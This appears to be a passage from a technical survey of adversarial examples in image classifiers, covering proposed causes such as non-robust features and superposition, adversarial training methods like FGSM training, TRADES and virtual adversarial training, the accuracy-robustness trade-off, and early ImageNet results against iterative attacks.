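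These networks became more vulnerable on enlarged images, while Tanay and Griffin's linear classifier did not. A likely reason is regularisation, which is any pressure towards simpler solutions during training. When an image is enlarged by copying pixels, a classifier can split each old weight evenly among the copies without changing the clean score or ε‖w‖₁. A support vector machine that penalises large weights tends towards this solution. A network starts with random weights, which differ from one copy to the next. These differences cancel on clean images because the copies are equal, so fitting the training data doesn't require removing them. An attacker can exploit all of them by pushing the copies in opposite directions. High dimension can therefore make a classifier more vulnerable, but how much depends on training.

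### Boundary tilting

Tanay and Griffin's own explanation also relies on directions in which the data hardly vary. Images occupy only a thin part of the space of all possible pixel values. A classifier's boundary has to separate the classes within that part, but it also extends outside, where the training data barely constrain it. If the boundary tilts to run close alongside the data, a small step off the data crosses it.

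A two-dimensional case shows how this works. The data vary widely from left to right, with one class on each side, and hardly at all up and down. An upright boundary through the middle separates the classes and is as far from both as possible. Tilting it towards the horizontal changes almost no labels, because the data lie close to the horizontal axis, but it brings the boundary closer to every point. In Tanay and Griffin's example, the variance is 1 in one direction and one millionth in the other. Tilting the boundary from 10% to 90% of a right angle changes the label of only 0.2% of the points, but brings the boundary about six times closer to a typical point. In many dimensions, a random perturbation would rarely point straight at such a boundary, which explains the networks' resistance to noise.

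They also built a linear classification problem without adversarial examples, using images of 100 × 100 pixels. The left half of each image is noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear classifier learns to ignore the left half and give every pixel in the right half equal weight. To reach its boundary, an attacker has to turn the right half grey, which would leave a person unsure of the class too. Linearity and 10,000 input dimensions are therefore not enough by themselves to produce adversarial examples.

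When they replaced 5% of these images with pure noise and trained without regularisation, the classifier fitted every training image by exploiting directions of low variance. This tilted its boundary until it ran almost parallel to the line between the two class averages, and barely visible, noise-like perturbations then made it misclassify images. The same happened on 3s and 7s under weak regularisation, where the harmful perturbation was faint and looked like random noise, as perturbations of ImageNet networks do. Strong regularisation made the harmful perturbation a visible pattern resembling the average 3 minus the average 7.

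Because of this resemblance, Tanay and Griffin suggested that adversarial examples for deep networks also come from overfitting, which suitable regularisation might cure. However, all their experiments used linear classifiers, and they acknowledged that nobody knew how to regularise a deep network in this way. Even for linear classifiers, the usual penalty failed when they rescaled the pixels before training. Their result contradicts the claim that linearity alone produces adversarial examples, but it limits the linear explanation more than it refutes it, since they too found linear models with imperceptible adversarial examples.

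### Are networks linear between an image and its FGSM example?

A network made of ReLU layers is piecewise linear, meaning that it divides the input space into regions and applies a different linear function in each. In *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) developed an algorithm that finds every point where a straight line through the input space crosses from one region to another. They applied it to the line between an image and an FGSM example that changes its label.

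The line crossed many regions, whereas under the strictest form of the linear explanation both ends would lie in the same one. In one set of normally trained networks, FGSM lines crossed a median of 1.36 times as many regions per unit of length as lines in random directions. The middle half of the ratios ran from 0.99 to 1.76, so about a quarter of the FGSM lines crossed no more regions per unit of length than random ones.

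Crossing many regions matters only if the gradient differs substantially between them, so Sotoudeh and Thakur compared the gradient at the original image with the gradients along the line. They found an average error of more than 250% and concluded that the assumption behind the linear explanation is false.

The measurement shows that the network is not close to linear over the whole step, but it is less informative about why the step works. A gradient that grew to three and a half times its original length without turning would also differ from the original by 250%, and every sign that FGSM uses would still be correct. The loss keeps rising as long as the perturbation has a positive dot product with the gradient along the way, a condition that Goodfellow and colleagues had already stated.

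The linear estimate is much more accurate over shorter distances. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks by several methods and attacked them with PGD at a budget of 0.5% of the pixel range, about a sixth of 8/255. A network's vulnerability depended almost entirely on the average size of its input gradient, whatever the training method. The first-order term dominates at that scale, but it may not at the larger budgets that most evaluations use.

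Sotoudeh and Thakur also found that networks trained to be robust, either against PGD or with a method called DiffAI, had up to five times fewer linear pieces over the same distance. These networks were therefore more linear, although they should be less linear if excessive linearity caused the vulnerability. The formula ε‖g‖₁ suggests a possible explanation, because it depends on how steep the loss is, and a straight loss can have a gentle slope. A linear network with small gradients resists small perturbations. The phrase "too linear" conflates straightness, which makes FGSM's estimate accurate, with steepness, which makes the perturbation harmful.

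### Non-robust features

None of this explains why training makes the loss steep in directions that people cannot see. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, look for the reason in the data. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if y · f(x) is positive on average, meaning that it tends to agree with the label. It is robust if that average stays positive even when an attacker chooses the worst perturbation of each image. A non-robust feature is useful but fails this test. Ordinary training rewards a network for using any useful feature, so the network learns faint patterns as well as ears and tails, and an attacker can reverse the faint patterns.

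To test this, they built a training set whose labels look wrong. For each CIFAR-10 image, they picked a target class and used 100 steps of PGD, with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, to make an ordinary network assign the image to that class. They then labeled the altered image as the target class, so a barely changed picture of a dog might be labeled a cat. They trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on unmodified images with their true labels.

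| Training data | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | Restricted ImageNet test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random target class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, each class given the next class's label | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give about 11% accuracy on Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of the ImageNet classes into nine broad ones, such as dog and bird, and 10% on CIFAR-10. Only the perturbations connected the new network's training images to their labels, yet what it learned from them carried over to real photographs. If the perturbations had been only a product of one network's overfitting, training on them should not have helped the new network classify real photographs.

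One objection is that the attack might have added traces of the target class's visible features. Ilyas and colleagues cite an analysis by Goh, which finds that such leakage can account for a small amount of the accuracy when the targets are random. This objection applies less to the last row of the table, where the visible features of each class consistently accompany the wrong label. A network that relied on those features would get almost every test image wrong, but the network got 43.7% right.

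In a companion experiment, the researchers modified the training images to keep mainly the features used by an adversarially trained network. Ordinary training on these images gave 85.4% clean accuracy and 21.9% robust accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, compared with 95.3% and 0% for ordinary training on the originals. Adversarial training reached 70.9% robust accuracy, so changing the data gave only part of that robustness.

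The account also explains why adversarial examples transfer between networks, since networks trained on similar data should learn similar non-robust features. Among five architectures, those that learned most from the relabelled images were also the most easily fooled by adversarial examples made for the original network.

Ilyas and colleagues reject local linearity as a full explanation, pointing out that some adversarial examples violate it and that less linear classifiers have not proved more robust. They disagree with Tanay and Griffin about overfitting too, because the patterns that fool a network also help it classify new images. Still, the linear and feature accounts largely explain different things. The sum over pixels shows how many faint changes can add up to a large effect, while non-robust features give a reason for a network to put weight on faint patterns.

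### The cause remains open

Ilyas and colleagues did not claim that non-robust features are the only cause of adversarial examples. They cite adversarial examples constructed by Nakkiran from which a new network learns nothing useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs", blind spots specific to one set of weights, and distinguishes them from examples that exploit non-robust features.

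Researchers also disagree about the nature of the features. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that many of them are small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, rather than meaningless regularities of a dataset. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether they are useful features at all, because if they were, a network should be able to learn good general representations from them alone.

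Newer work studies superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so the directions for different concepts cannot all be at right angles. For instance, three concepts in a plane might have directions 120 degrees apart. Moving one unit along the first direction then lowers the reading for each of the other two concepts by half a unit, although nothing about them has changed. An attacker can use this interference to alter the reading for one concept by moving along the directions of others.

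Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, propose superposition as a major cause of adversarial examples, and possibly the main one. In their toy models, changing the amount of superposition changed robustness, and adversarial training changed the amount of superposition. In ResNet18, an ordinary image network, they showed only that adversarial training changes superposition, which leaves open whether reducing superposition would make a real network robust. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, claim more modestly that superposition is enough to create vulnerability in synthetic settings, and present this as a complement to earlier explanations.

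*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) states that researchers have reached no consensus on the cause of adversarial examples. It argues that they arise because the set of inputs a network assigns to a concept has far too many dimensions. It also cites Stutz and colleagues, who found adversarial examples on the surface where the data lie, as a difficulty for accounts in which networks fail only away from the data. *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models* (July 2026) still lists local linearity, non-robust features and the geometry of decision boundaries as proposed causes, and adds another, the directions that a network's intermediate layers shrink most.

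FGSM does not depend on how this dispute is resolved, because its derivation uses only the gradient at one point, and its measured error rates on ordinary networks hold whatever made the gradient steep. The explanation matters more for judging a defence. One step comes close to the worst perturbation only if the signs of the gradient stay mostly the same across the whole perturbation budget. Training on FGSM examples can produce a network that breaks this condition but can still be fooled by other perturbations within the budget.

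## Training on clean and adversarial losses together, from 2014

The first experiments with adversarial training stayed small because every adversarial example took a long L-BFGS search. FGSM needs a single gradient, so Goodfellow and colleagues could make a new adversarial example for every training image at every step. They trained networks on a weighted average of two losses:

L_mix(θ, x, y) = α · L(θ, x, y) + (1 − α) · L(θ, x_adv, y).

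The first term is the loss on the original image x. The second is the loss on its FGSM version, x_adv, which keeps the correct label y. Setting α = 1 gives ordinary training, and α = 0 gives training on adversarial examples alone, which later researchers preferred for defending against multi-step attacks. Goodfellow and colleagues first guessed α = 0.5, which worked well enough that they did not try other values.

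### One training step

For each batch of images, the training program does four things:

1. It runs the images through the network, computes the clean loss, and backpropagates this loss to both the weights and the pixels.
2. It turns the pixel gradients into an FGSM perturbation and adds it to each image.
3. It runs the altered images through the same network, with the same weights and the correct labels, and backpropagates the second loss to the weights.
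4. It averages the two weight gradients in the proportions α and 1 − α, then moves the weights a little in the direction that lowers the mixture.

The network processes each image twice instead of once, so training takes about twice as much computation. The weights have changed by the time an image comes up again, so step 2 produces a different perturbation, and the network always trains against an attack on its current weights.

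The weight update treats the perturbation as a constant, although it depends on the weights. If the loss gradient at one pixel is 0.001, FGSM raises that pixel by ε. A tiny change in the weights could turn the gradient into −0.001, and FGSM would then lower the pixel by ε instead. Backpropagation doesn't account for this reversal, because the derivative of the sign function is zero everywhere except at zero, where it is undefined. The update therefore makes the network better at resisting the current perturbation, without accounting for how the perturbation will change with the new weights.

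Goodfellow and colleagues also tried attacks that do have a useful derivative, such as adding the scaled gradient itself or rotating the image slightly. Training on these attacks could account for how the attacker would respond to changes in the model, but it improved generalisation much less than training with the fast gradient sign method. They suspected that these adversarial examples were easier to resist.

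### The adversarial loss in logistic regression

Logistic regression shows exactly what the second term does, because FGSM finds the worst perturbation there. Write m = y(w·x + b) for the margin, which is positive when the classifier is right, and ζ(z) for log(1 + exp z). The clean loss is then ζ(−m). The worst perturbation lowers the margin by ε‖w‖₁, so the adversarial loss is

ζ(ε‖w‖₁ − y(w·x + b)).

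The paper prints the formula as ζ(y(ε‖w‖₁ − w·x − b)), which is correct only for y = +1. For y = −1, it subtracts ε‖w‖₁ instead of adding it, as if the attacker were helping the classifier.

The table compares the losses at two margins when ε‖w‖₁ = 3. The last column shows L1 weight decay, an older technique that adds a multiple of ‖w‖₁ to the loss, here ε‖w‖₁.

| Margin | Clean loss | Adversarial loss | Mixture, α = 0.5 | Clean loss plus L1 penalty |
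|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.127 | 1.313 | 0.720 | 3.127 |
| 8 | 0.0003 | 0.007 | 0.004 | 3.0003 |

At a margin of 2, the classifier gives the correct label a probability of 88%, but the attack lowers the margin to −1 and changes the predicted label. At a margin of 8, the attack leaves a margin of 5, and the adversarial loss is almost zero. The L1 penalty is 3 in both cases. The adversarial loss also shrinks the weights much less strongly in the second case. With the clean margin held fixed, its slope with respect to ‖w‖₁ falls from 0.73ε to 0.007ε, while the slope of the L1 penalty is always ε.

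Scaling up a classifier's weights and bias is not enough to reduce the adversarial loss. If they all double, the margin rises from 2 to 4, but ε‖w‖₁ rises from 3 to 6, and the adversarial loss increases from 1.313 to 2.127. Reducing the loss requires weights that give a larger margin for the same ‖w‖₁. If no such weights exist, the penalty never disappears, and Goodfellow and colleagues warn that adversarial training then makes underfitting worse.

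L1 weight decay overestimates the damage a perturbation can do even more when there are many classes, because it treats each class's score as if an attacker could disturb it separately. A single perturbation can rarely line up with the weights of every class at once. In maxout networks on MNIST, adversarial training worked well with ε = 0.25. An L1 coefficient of 0.0025 on the first layer, a hundred times smaller, was still so large that the network got stuck at more than 5% error on its training data. Smaller coefficients allowed training to succeed but did not improve generalisation.

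In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten 5s from 7s, using only the adversarial loss with ε = 0.2. Compared with ordinary training, this reduced ‖w‖₁ from 41.1 to 13.7, and so reduced the largest shift an attack could cause in the score from 8.2 to 2.7. Test accuracy under attack rose from 15% to 75%, while clean accuracy on the training images fell from 98.4% to 94.1%. The paper also gives a clean test accuracy of 70%, which must be an error, because accuracy under attack cannot exceed clean accuracy.

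### Results on MNIST

Goodfellow and colleagues wanted better accuracy on ordinary digits as well as resistance to attack. They used the permutation-invariant version of MNIST, which gives the network no information about which pixels are neighbours. A maxout network with dropout misclassified 0.94% of clean test images, and adversarial training reduced this to 0.84%, a difference of ten images.

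They then enlarged the network from 240 to 1,600 units per layer. Ordinary training overfitted slightly at this size and gave an error of 1.14%. During adversarial training, the clean error on held-out validation images levelled off while the adversarial error kept changing, so they used the adversarial validation error to choose the length of training and retrained on all 60,000 images. Four of five runs reached 0.77% and the fifth 0.83%, for an average of 0.782%. This was the best published result on the task, though statistically indistinguishable from the previous best of 0.79%.

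The effect on FGSM error at ε = 0.25 was far larger:

| Training | Model used to compute the attack | Error | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | The same model | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Random noise, +ε or −ε per pixel | The same model | 86.2% | 97.3% |
| Random noise, uniform between −ε and +ε | The same model | 90.4% | 97.8% |
| Adversarial | The same model | 17.9% | 81.4% |
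| Adversarial | The ordinary model | 19.6% | – |
| Ordinary | The adversarially trained model | 40.9% | – |

The two noise experiments tested whether training on any altered digits would work as well as adversarial training. Training with random noise did not, even though the noise was as large per pixel as the FGSM perturbation. Random changes mostly cancel out, so they rarely make an image harder to classify and often make it easier. Adversarial training in effect picks the hardest of the noisy images. Goodfellow and colleagues also trained a network never to assign a confident label to pure Gaussian noise, and this did not significantly reduce its error on real digits either.

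The adversarially trained network still misclassified 17.9% of digits attacked with FGSM perturbations computed on the network itself, and did so with high confidence. Perturbations computed on the ordinary model caused more errors (19.6%), a sign that the white-box attack was too weak. FGSM was therefore missing harmful perturbations within the budget. Goodfellow and colleagues tested no multi-step attack, so the 17.9% measures only how the network fares against the attack used in training.

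Goodfellow and colleagues expected adversarial training to help only models with enough capacity. A network with a large enough hidden layer can keep its output constant near each training image and still give different images different labels, but a linear model cannot. For the same reason, perturbing the last hidden layer caused underfitting, because only a linear classifier follows it. Szegedy and colleagues had found that perturbing hidden layers worked best, but their network used sigmoid units, whose outputs have a fixed range. Units without an upper limit can make their outputs so large that a perturbation of size ε hardly matters. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that it was usually better to perturb the input.

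### Virtual adversarial training

FGSM needs the correct label to compute the loss, so the mixed objective cannot use unlabelled images. Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2015), in *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training*, removed this requirement by comparing the model with itself. Their method looks for a small perturbation r that changes the model's predicted probabilities most, then trains the model to change them less. It measures the change by the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. The complete objective is

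clean loss on labelled images + λ · average of KL(p(x) ‖ p(x + r)) over all images,

where p(x) stands for the probabilities that the model assigns to the classes. Miyato and colleagues call the perturbation "virtual" because the model's own prediction takes the place of the missing label.

The divergence has its minimum, zero, at r = 0, so its gradient there is also zero and can't be used to find r. The method therefore uses curvature. It moves a very short distance from the original image in a random direction and computes the gradient at that point. This gradient leans towards the direction in which the predictions change fastest, and the method rescales it to an ℓ2 norm of ε. Repeating the procedure makes the direction more accurate, but one round was enough in the experiments. The method takes at most three times as much computation as ordinary training.

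Unlike the FGSM perturbation, this one has a usable derivative with respect to the weights. Miyato and colleagues tried including that derivative in training, but it fluctuated so much that training no longer regularised the model effectively. They got better results by treating the perturbation as a constant, as Goodfellow and colleagues had done. The flatness of the sign function may therefore have reduced generalisation only slightly in one-step training.

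For logistic regression, the new penalty is approximately ½p(1 − p)ε²‖w‖₂², where p is the predicted probability of one class. Like the adversarial loss, it shrinks as the model becomes confident, but it shrinks even when the model is wrong, because it does not depend on the label. Only the clean loss on labelled images corrects such confident mistakes.

*Virtual Adversarial Training* (Miyato, Maeda and colleagues, 2017) compared training methods on the permutation-invariant MNIST task. The clean test error was 1.11% for ordinary training, 0.84% with random perturbations, 0.79% for adversarial training with an ℓ∞ budget (FGSM training), 0.71% for adversarial training with an ℓ2 budget, and 0.64% for the virtual method. Part of the virtual method's advantage over FGSM training may come from its ℓ2 norm, since changing the norm alone accounts for about half of the difference.

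The method helped more when labels were scarce. On CIFAR-10 with only 4,000 labelled images, the error was 18.6% with random perturbations and 14.9% with virtual adversarial ones. On MNIST with 100 labelled digits, the two errors were 6.8% and 1.4%. These errors were measured on unmodified images, so they show that worst-case perturbations improve generalisation more than random ones do, but not that the models withstand a strong attack.

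### The accuracy-robustness trade-off

Adversarial training improved clean accuracy on MNIST, which encouraged the view that it was an especially good form of data augmentation. Tsipras and colleagues tested this by varying the number of training images. With few images, adversarial training raised clean accuracy, especially on MNIST. As they added more images, the benefit shrank, and eventually the adversarially trained models became less accurate on clean images than ordinary ones.

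Leaving out the clean images may have caused the loss of accuracy. To check, they also trained on batches that were half clean and half adversarial images, as earlier work on ImageNet had advised. They generated the adversarial images with PGD instead of FGSM.

| Dataset and ℓ∞ budget | Clean accuracy: ordinary / half-half / all adversarial | Robust accuracy: ordinary / half-half / all adversarial |
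|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.31% / 99.43% / 99.36% | 29.45% / 95.29% / 95.05% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.31% / 99.17% / 97.37% | 0.00% / 89.51% / 89.92% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 92.20% / 90.13% / 89.64% | 0.99% / 69.10% / 69.92% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 92.20% / 84.72% / 79.57% | 0.00% / 37.56% / 41.93% |

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, including clean images in training raised clean accuracy by 5.2 points and lowered robust accuracy by 4.4 points. The half-half network was still 7.5 points less accurate on clean images than the ordinary one. The trade-off was much better on MNIST at 0.3, where clean accuracy rose by 1.8 points and robust accuracy fell by only 0.4 points. At the smallest MNIST budget, the mixture slightly improved both figures.

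Tsipras and colleagues then constructed a classification problem in which a trade-off is unavoidable. Each input has one strong feature, equal to +1 or −1, which matches the label y 95% of the time. It also has d weak features, each with a mean of ηy and a standard deviation of 1, where η is small. A single weak feature is almost useless for predicting the label, but the average of all d is very informative. With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a classifier that uses this average is right more than 99% of the time.

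An attacker with ε = 2η = 0.06 can shift the average of every weak feature from ηy to −ηy. The weak features then look exactly like those of the other class, and the averaging classifier is right less than 1% of the time. The strong feature hardly changes, so a classifier that uses it alone has 95% accuracy with or without the attack.

No classifier can have both 99% clean accuracy and 95% robust accuracy. An attacked input of class +1 whose strong feature is also +1 looks just like a clean input of class −1 whose strong feature is wrong, so a classifier that gets the first right must get the second wrong. The first case is 19 times as common as the second (95% against 5%), so each percentage point of clean error allows at most 19 points of robust accuracy. Any classifier with at least 99% clean accuracy therefore has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with at least 96% has at most 76%.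 This limit comes from the data distribution, so more training data doesn't raise it.

Robust training made networks' input gradients follow edges and other visible structures, a benefit that accuracy does not measure. The input gradients of ordinary networks looked like noise. When Tsipras and colleagues attacked the robust networks with much larger perturbation budgets than those used in training, the altered images often looked like the wrong class to people as well.

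### TRADES

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, separated the two goals in the loss itself. An attack succeeds on an image either because the model already misclassifies it or because the model classifies it correctly but has a decision boundary within distance ε. Robust error is therefore the sum of clean error and what they call boundary error. Their training method, TRADES, has one term for each:

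L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max L(f(x), f(x′)), with the maximum over all x′ within the budget.

The first term in TRADES is the ordinary clean loss. The second compares the prediction for the altered image x′ with the prediction for the original image, whereas the mixed objective of 2014 compares it with the correct label. If the model misclassifies the original, the second term only penalizes differences between the two predictions, and the first term has to correct the mistake. The second term resembles the one in virtual adversarial training, and its gradient is also zero at the original image. TRADES therefore starts the search for x′ by adding a little random noise, then takes several PGD steps.

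The coefficient 1/λ sets the weight on boundary error. With a ResNet-18 network on CIFAR-10 and ε = 0.031, raising 1/λ from 0.1 to 1 increased robust accuracy from 26.5% to 44.7% and reduced clean accuracy from 91.3% to 87.0%. Raising it further, from 1 to 5, added only 6.0 points of robust accuracy and reduced clean accuracy by another 5.3 points. On MNIST with ε = 0.1, raising 1/λ from 0.1 to 5 increased robust accuracy from 91.1% to 95.7% and reduced clean accuracy by only a quarter of a point.

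Zhang and colleagues also trained larger networks of one design with different losses and attacked them with 20-step PGD:

| Training loss on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at ε = 0.031 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean loss plus adversarial loss | 85.25% | 45.89% |
| Adversarial loss alone | 85.49% | 47.66% |
| TRADES, 1/λ = 1 | 88.64% | 49.14% |
| TRADES, 1/λ = 6 | 84.92% | 56.61% |

TRADES with 1/λ = 6 was 10.7 points more robust than training on the sum of clean and adversarial losses, at almost the same clean accuracy. Its clean error was 15.1% and its boundary error 28.3%, compared with 11.4% and 39.5% for 1/λ = 1. An attack with 1,000 steps lowered robust accuracy at 1/λ = 6 only from 56.61% to 56.43%, so stopping PGD early does not explain the advantage, although a different kind of attack might find more adversarial examples.

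The first row of the table uses multi-step adversarial examples, not FGSM. Zhang and colleagues first tried single-step examples with the same loss on CIFAR-10, but the trained network could not withstand a multi-step attack at all, even though the loss also included clean images.

### Separate batch statistics for clean and adversarial images

AdvProp, a training method from 2019, uses adversarial examples to raise clean accuracy, which was the original aim of adversarial training. It addresses a side effect of batch normalisation, a layer in many image networks that rescales each unit's values using their mean and variance over the batch. Adversarial images produce different means and variances from clean ones, so if a batch contains both, the layer rescales them all using a combined mean and variance that suit neither group.

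AdvProp adds the clean and adversarial losses as before, and both kinds of image train the same main weights, but each kind has its own batch statistics. At test time, the network uses only the clean statistics, so it can learn from adversarial examples without applying their statistics to clean images. A gain in clean accuracy from AdvProp shows that the loss of accuracy in mixed training depends partly on how the network handles the mixture. It does not show that a network can be both fully accurate and robust, because AdvProp aims at accuracy on clean images.

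### Is the trade-off inherent?

Networks trained without adversarial examples show a similar pattern. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, a 2018 comparison of 18 ImageNet models, found that more accurate models tended to be fooled by smaller perturbations. According to its fitted curve, the ℓ∞ size of the perturbation needed to fool a model falls by about two thirds as accuracy rises from 60% to 80%. The models also differed in architecture, so the comparison cannot show that accuracy itself caused the vulnerability.

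Mathematical results can establish a cause, but only for data that meet their assumptions. Zhang and colleagues give an extreme example in which the correct label alternates along a line every ε. A classifier that is always correct on clean inputs has 100% robust error, while one that always gives the same answer has 50% clean error and 50% robust error. But a perturbation within the budget can move an input in this example to a point where the other label is correct, and budgets are meant to be too small for that. If all images from different classes are more than 2ε apart, their sets of allowed perturbations do not overlap, so some function classifies every image correctly under any allowed perturbation, though a network may still fail to learn it.

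*On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (2026) cites Nakkiran for this second possibility. In his account, robust training conflicts with simplicity, and accuracy falls because the available classifiers are not complex enough. The loss of accuracy would then result from the choice of model, and a more complex model could avoid it.

Other recent work also finds unavoidable costs in restricted settings. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves that, for simplified transformers on data drawn from bell-shaped clusters, adversarial training leaves a fixed excess of clean error even with unlimited data, except in one special case. *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) calls the trade-off fundamental and cites Javanmard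 and colleagues, who established limits for any algorithm in linear settings. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states the general theorem more cautiously, claiming only that some distributions force the trade-off. None of these proofs settles whether photographs follow such a distribution.

Tsipras and colleagues question whether human vision shows that photographs can be classified both accurately and robustly. They argue that people are less accurate than the best models on some benchmarks, possibly because the models use non-robust features that people ignore. If so, a robust model would have to give up the last few points of benchmark accuracy, even if it recognised objects as well as a person does.

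Extra data can recover some of the lost clean accuracy. The second term of TRADES needs no labels, so it can also use unlabelled images. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) combines this term with self-training, in which an ordinary, accurate network first labels the extra images and the robust network then learns to match those labels under attack. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) credits such methods with achieving more robustness for the same clean accuracy, but still describes the trade-off as hard to handle. Some of the accuracy lost on CIFAR-10 is therefore due to a shortage of training images. It is still unknown how much of the loss would remain with unlimited images and a large enough network.

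## ImageNet models that resist one-step attacks and fail against iterative ones, 2016

Goodfellow and colleagues had trained models on FGSM examples of small images and tested them only with FGSM. In 2016, three researchers, including Goodfellow, applied the method to ImageNet and also tested with a stronger attack that repeats the gradient step many times. Their adversarially trained model classified about three quarters of the images correctly under a one-step attack and almost none under the strongest iterative attack.

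### Iterative attacks and the least-likely class

FGSM computes the gradient at the original image and moves every pixel by the full ε, even if the gradient changes sign along the way. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, replaced this with many small steps, each with a new gradient:

x₀ = x, xₜ₊₁ = clip(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y))).

They called this the basic iterative method. Here α is the step size, and the clip function keeps each pixel within ε of its original value and between 0 and 255. With ε = 16, a pixel that starts at 100 can end anywhere from 84 to 116. FGSM moves it to one end of that range, whereas the iterative attack can raise it for five steps and then lower it if the gradient changes sign. Projected gradient descent uses the same procedure but usually starts from a random point within those limits.

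Kurakin and colleagues set α to 1, one brightness level, and used the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε iterations. That gives 10 iterations for ε = 8 and 20 for ε = 16, enough for a pixel to change by the full ε without too much computation.

ImageNet called for another change. An attack that only raises the loss for the correct label may turn one breed of sled dog into another, which is hardly an interesting mistake among 1,000 classes. The researchers therefore aimed at the least-likely class, the one to which the network gives the lowest probability on the original image. The one-step version is

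x_adv = x − ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y_LL)),

where y_LL is the least-likely class. The minus sign is there because the attacker now wants to lower the loss for the wrong label. The iterative version repeats this in small clipped steps. Neither version uses the true label, which later turned out to matter.

### The training recipe

*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) applied adversarial training to Inception v3, a large convolutional network. Fifty machines each processed batches of 32 images, for about 150,000 training steps. In each batch, the program replaced 16 of the clean images with adversarial versions computed on the current network. The loss was

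[sum of the 16 clean losses + λ · sum of the 16 adversarial losses] / (16 + 16λ), with λ = 0.3.

The adversarial images therefore had 4.8/20.8, or about 23%, of the total weight. Earlier adversarial training had used both the clean and adversarial versions of every image. Replacing half the images kept the batch at 32 and required gradients for only 16 extra images, so training took about 1.5 times as much computation as training without adversarial images, instead of twice as much. The formula also let the researchers adjust the number of adversarial images and their weight separately.

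The researchers chose to make 16 of the 32 images in each training batch adversarial after comparing several numbers. With 4 adversarial images per batch, accuracy was 78.3% on clean images and 65.8% under the one-step least-likely attack at ε = 16. With 16 adversarial images, accuracy was 77.6% on clean images and 75.4% under attack. Making all 32 adversarial raised accuracy under attack by only 0.4 points and lowered clean accuracy by another 1.3 points.

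Networks trained with a fixed ε became robust only to that value. The program therefore drew a new ε for each image, using the absolute value of a normal variable with a standard deviation of 8, cut off at 16. This made small perturbations more common than large ones, and about 72% of the images had an ε below 8.

The researchers also compared one-step attacks for use in training. After 90,000 steps, they tested each network with FGSM at ε = 16. Accuracy was 36.7% without adversarial training, 72.2% after training on attacks aimed at the least-likely class, and 72.5% after training on attacks aimed at a random wrong class. Training on FGSM with the network's predicted label in place of the true one gave 40.0%, and training on random noise gave lower accuracy than no adversarial training. The researchers used attacks aimed at the least-likely class in their main experiments.

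Later results count against one part of the recipe, mixing clean and adversarial images in the same batch. Kurakin and colleagues found this important when training Inception v3, which uses batch normalisation. In *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, Xie and Yuille (2019) trained a different ImageNet network on 30-step attacks. Under a 2,000-step attack at ε = 16, its accuracy was 20.9% with mixed batches and 39.2% with adversarial images alone. When they kept the clean images but computed batch statistics separately for the two kinds, accuracy was 38.3%, so most of the loss came from the shared statistics.

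### Success against one step, failure against twenty

The table gives accuracy on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. On clean images, the ordinary network reached 78.4% and the adversarially trained one 77.6%. The largest perturbation limit, 16 brightness steps, is four times the usual one for ImageNet.

| Attack | Training | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step least-likely | Ordinary | 30.8% | 27.2% | 27.2% | 29.5% |
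| One-step least-likely | Adversarial | 73.5% | 74.0% | 74.5% | 73.9% |
| Iterative least-likely | Ordinary | 23.3% | 5.5% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| Iterative least-likely | Adversarial | 29.1% | 7.5% | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| Basic iterative | Ordinary | 31.4% | 28.1% | 26.4% | 25.9% |
| Basic iterative | Adversarial | 30.0% | 25.2% | 23.5% | 23.2% |

Adversarial training looks almost completely successful against the attack used in training. Accuracy at ε = 16 rose from 29.5% to 73.9%, while clean accuracy fell by less than one point. Kurakin and colleagues suggested that clean accuracy fell because ImageNet models still made many errors on their training images, and adversarial training acts as a regulariser, which can add to those errors.

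Under the iterative least-likely attack at ε = 16, the adversarially trained network kept 1.5% accuracy, compared with 0.7% for the ordinary network. Under the basic iterative attack, it did slightly worse than the ordinary network at every budget. But the basic attack is a poor measure of either network's robustness. At ε = 16 it left the ordinary network with 25.9% accuracy, compared with 0.7% under the least-likely attack, so it failed to find an existing adversarial example for at least a quarter of the images.

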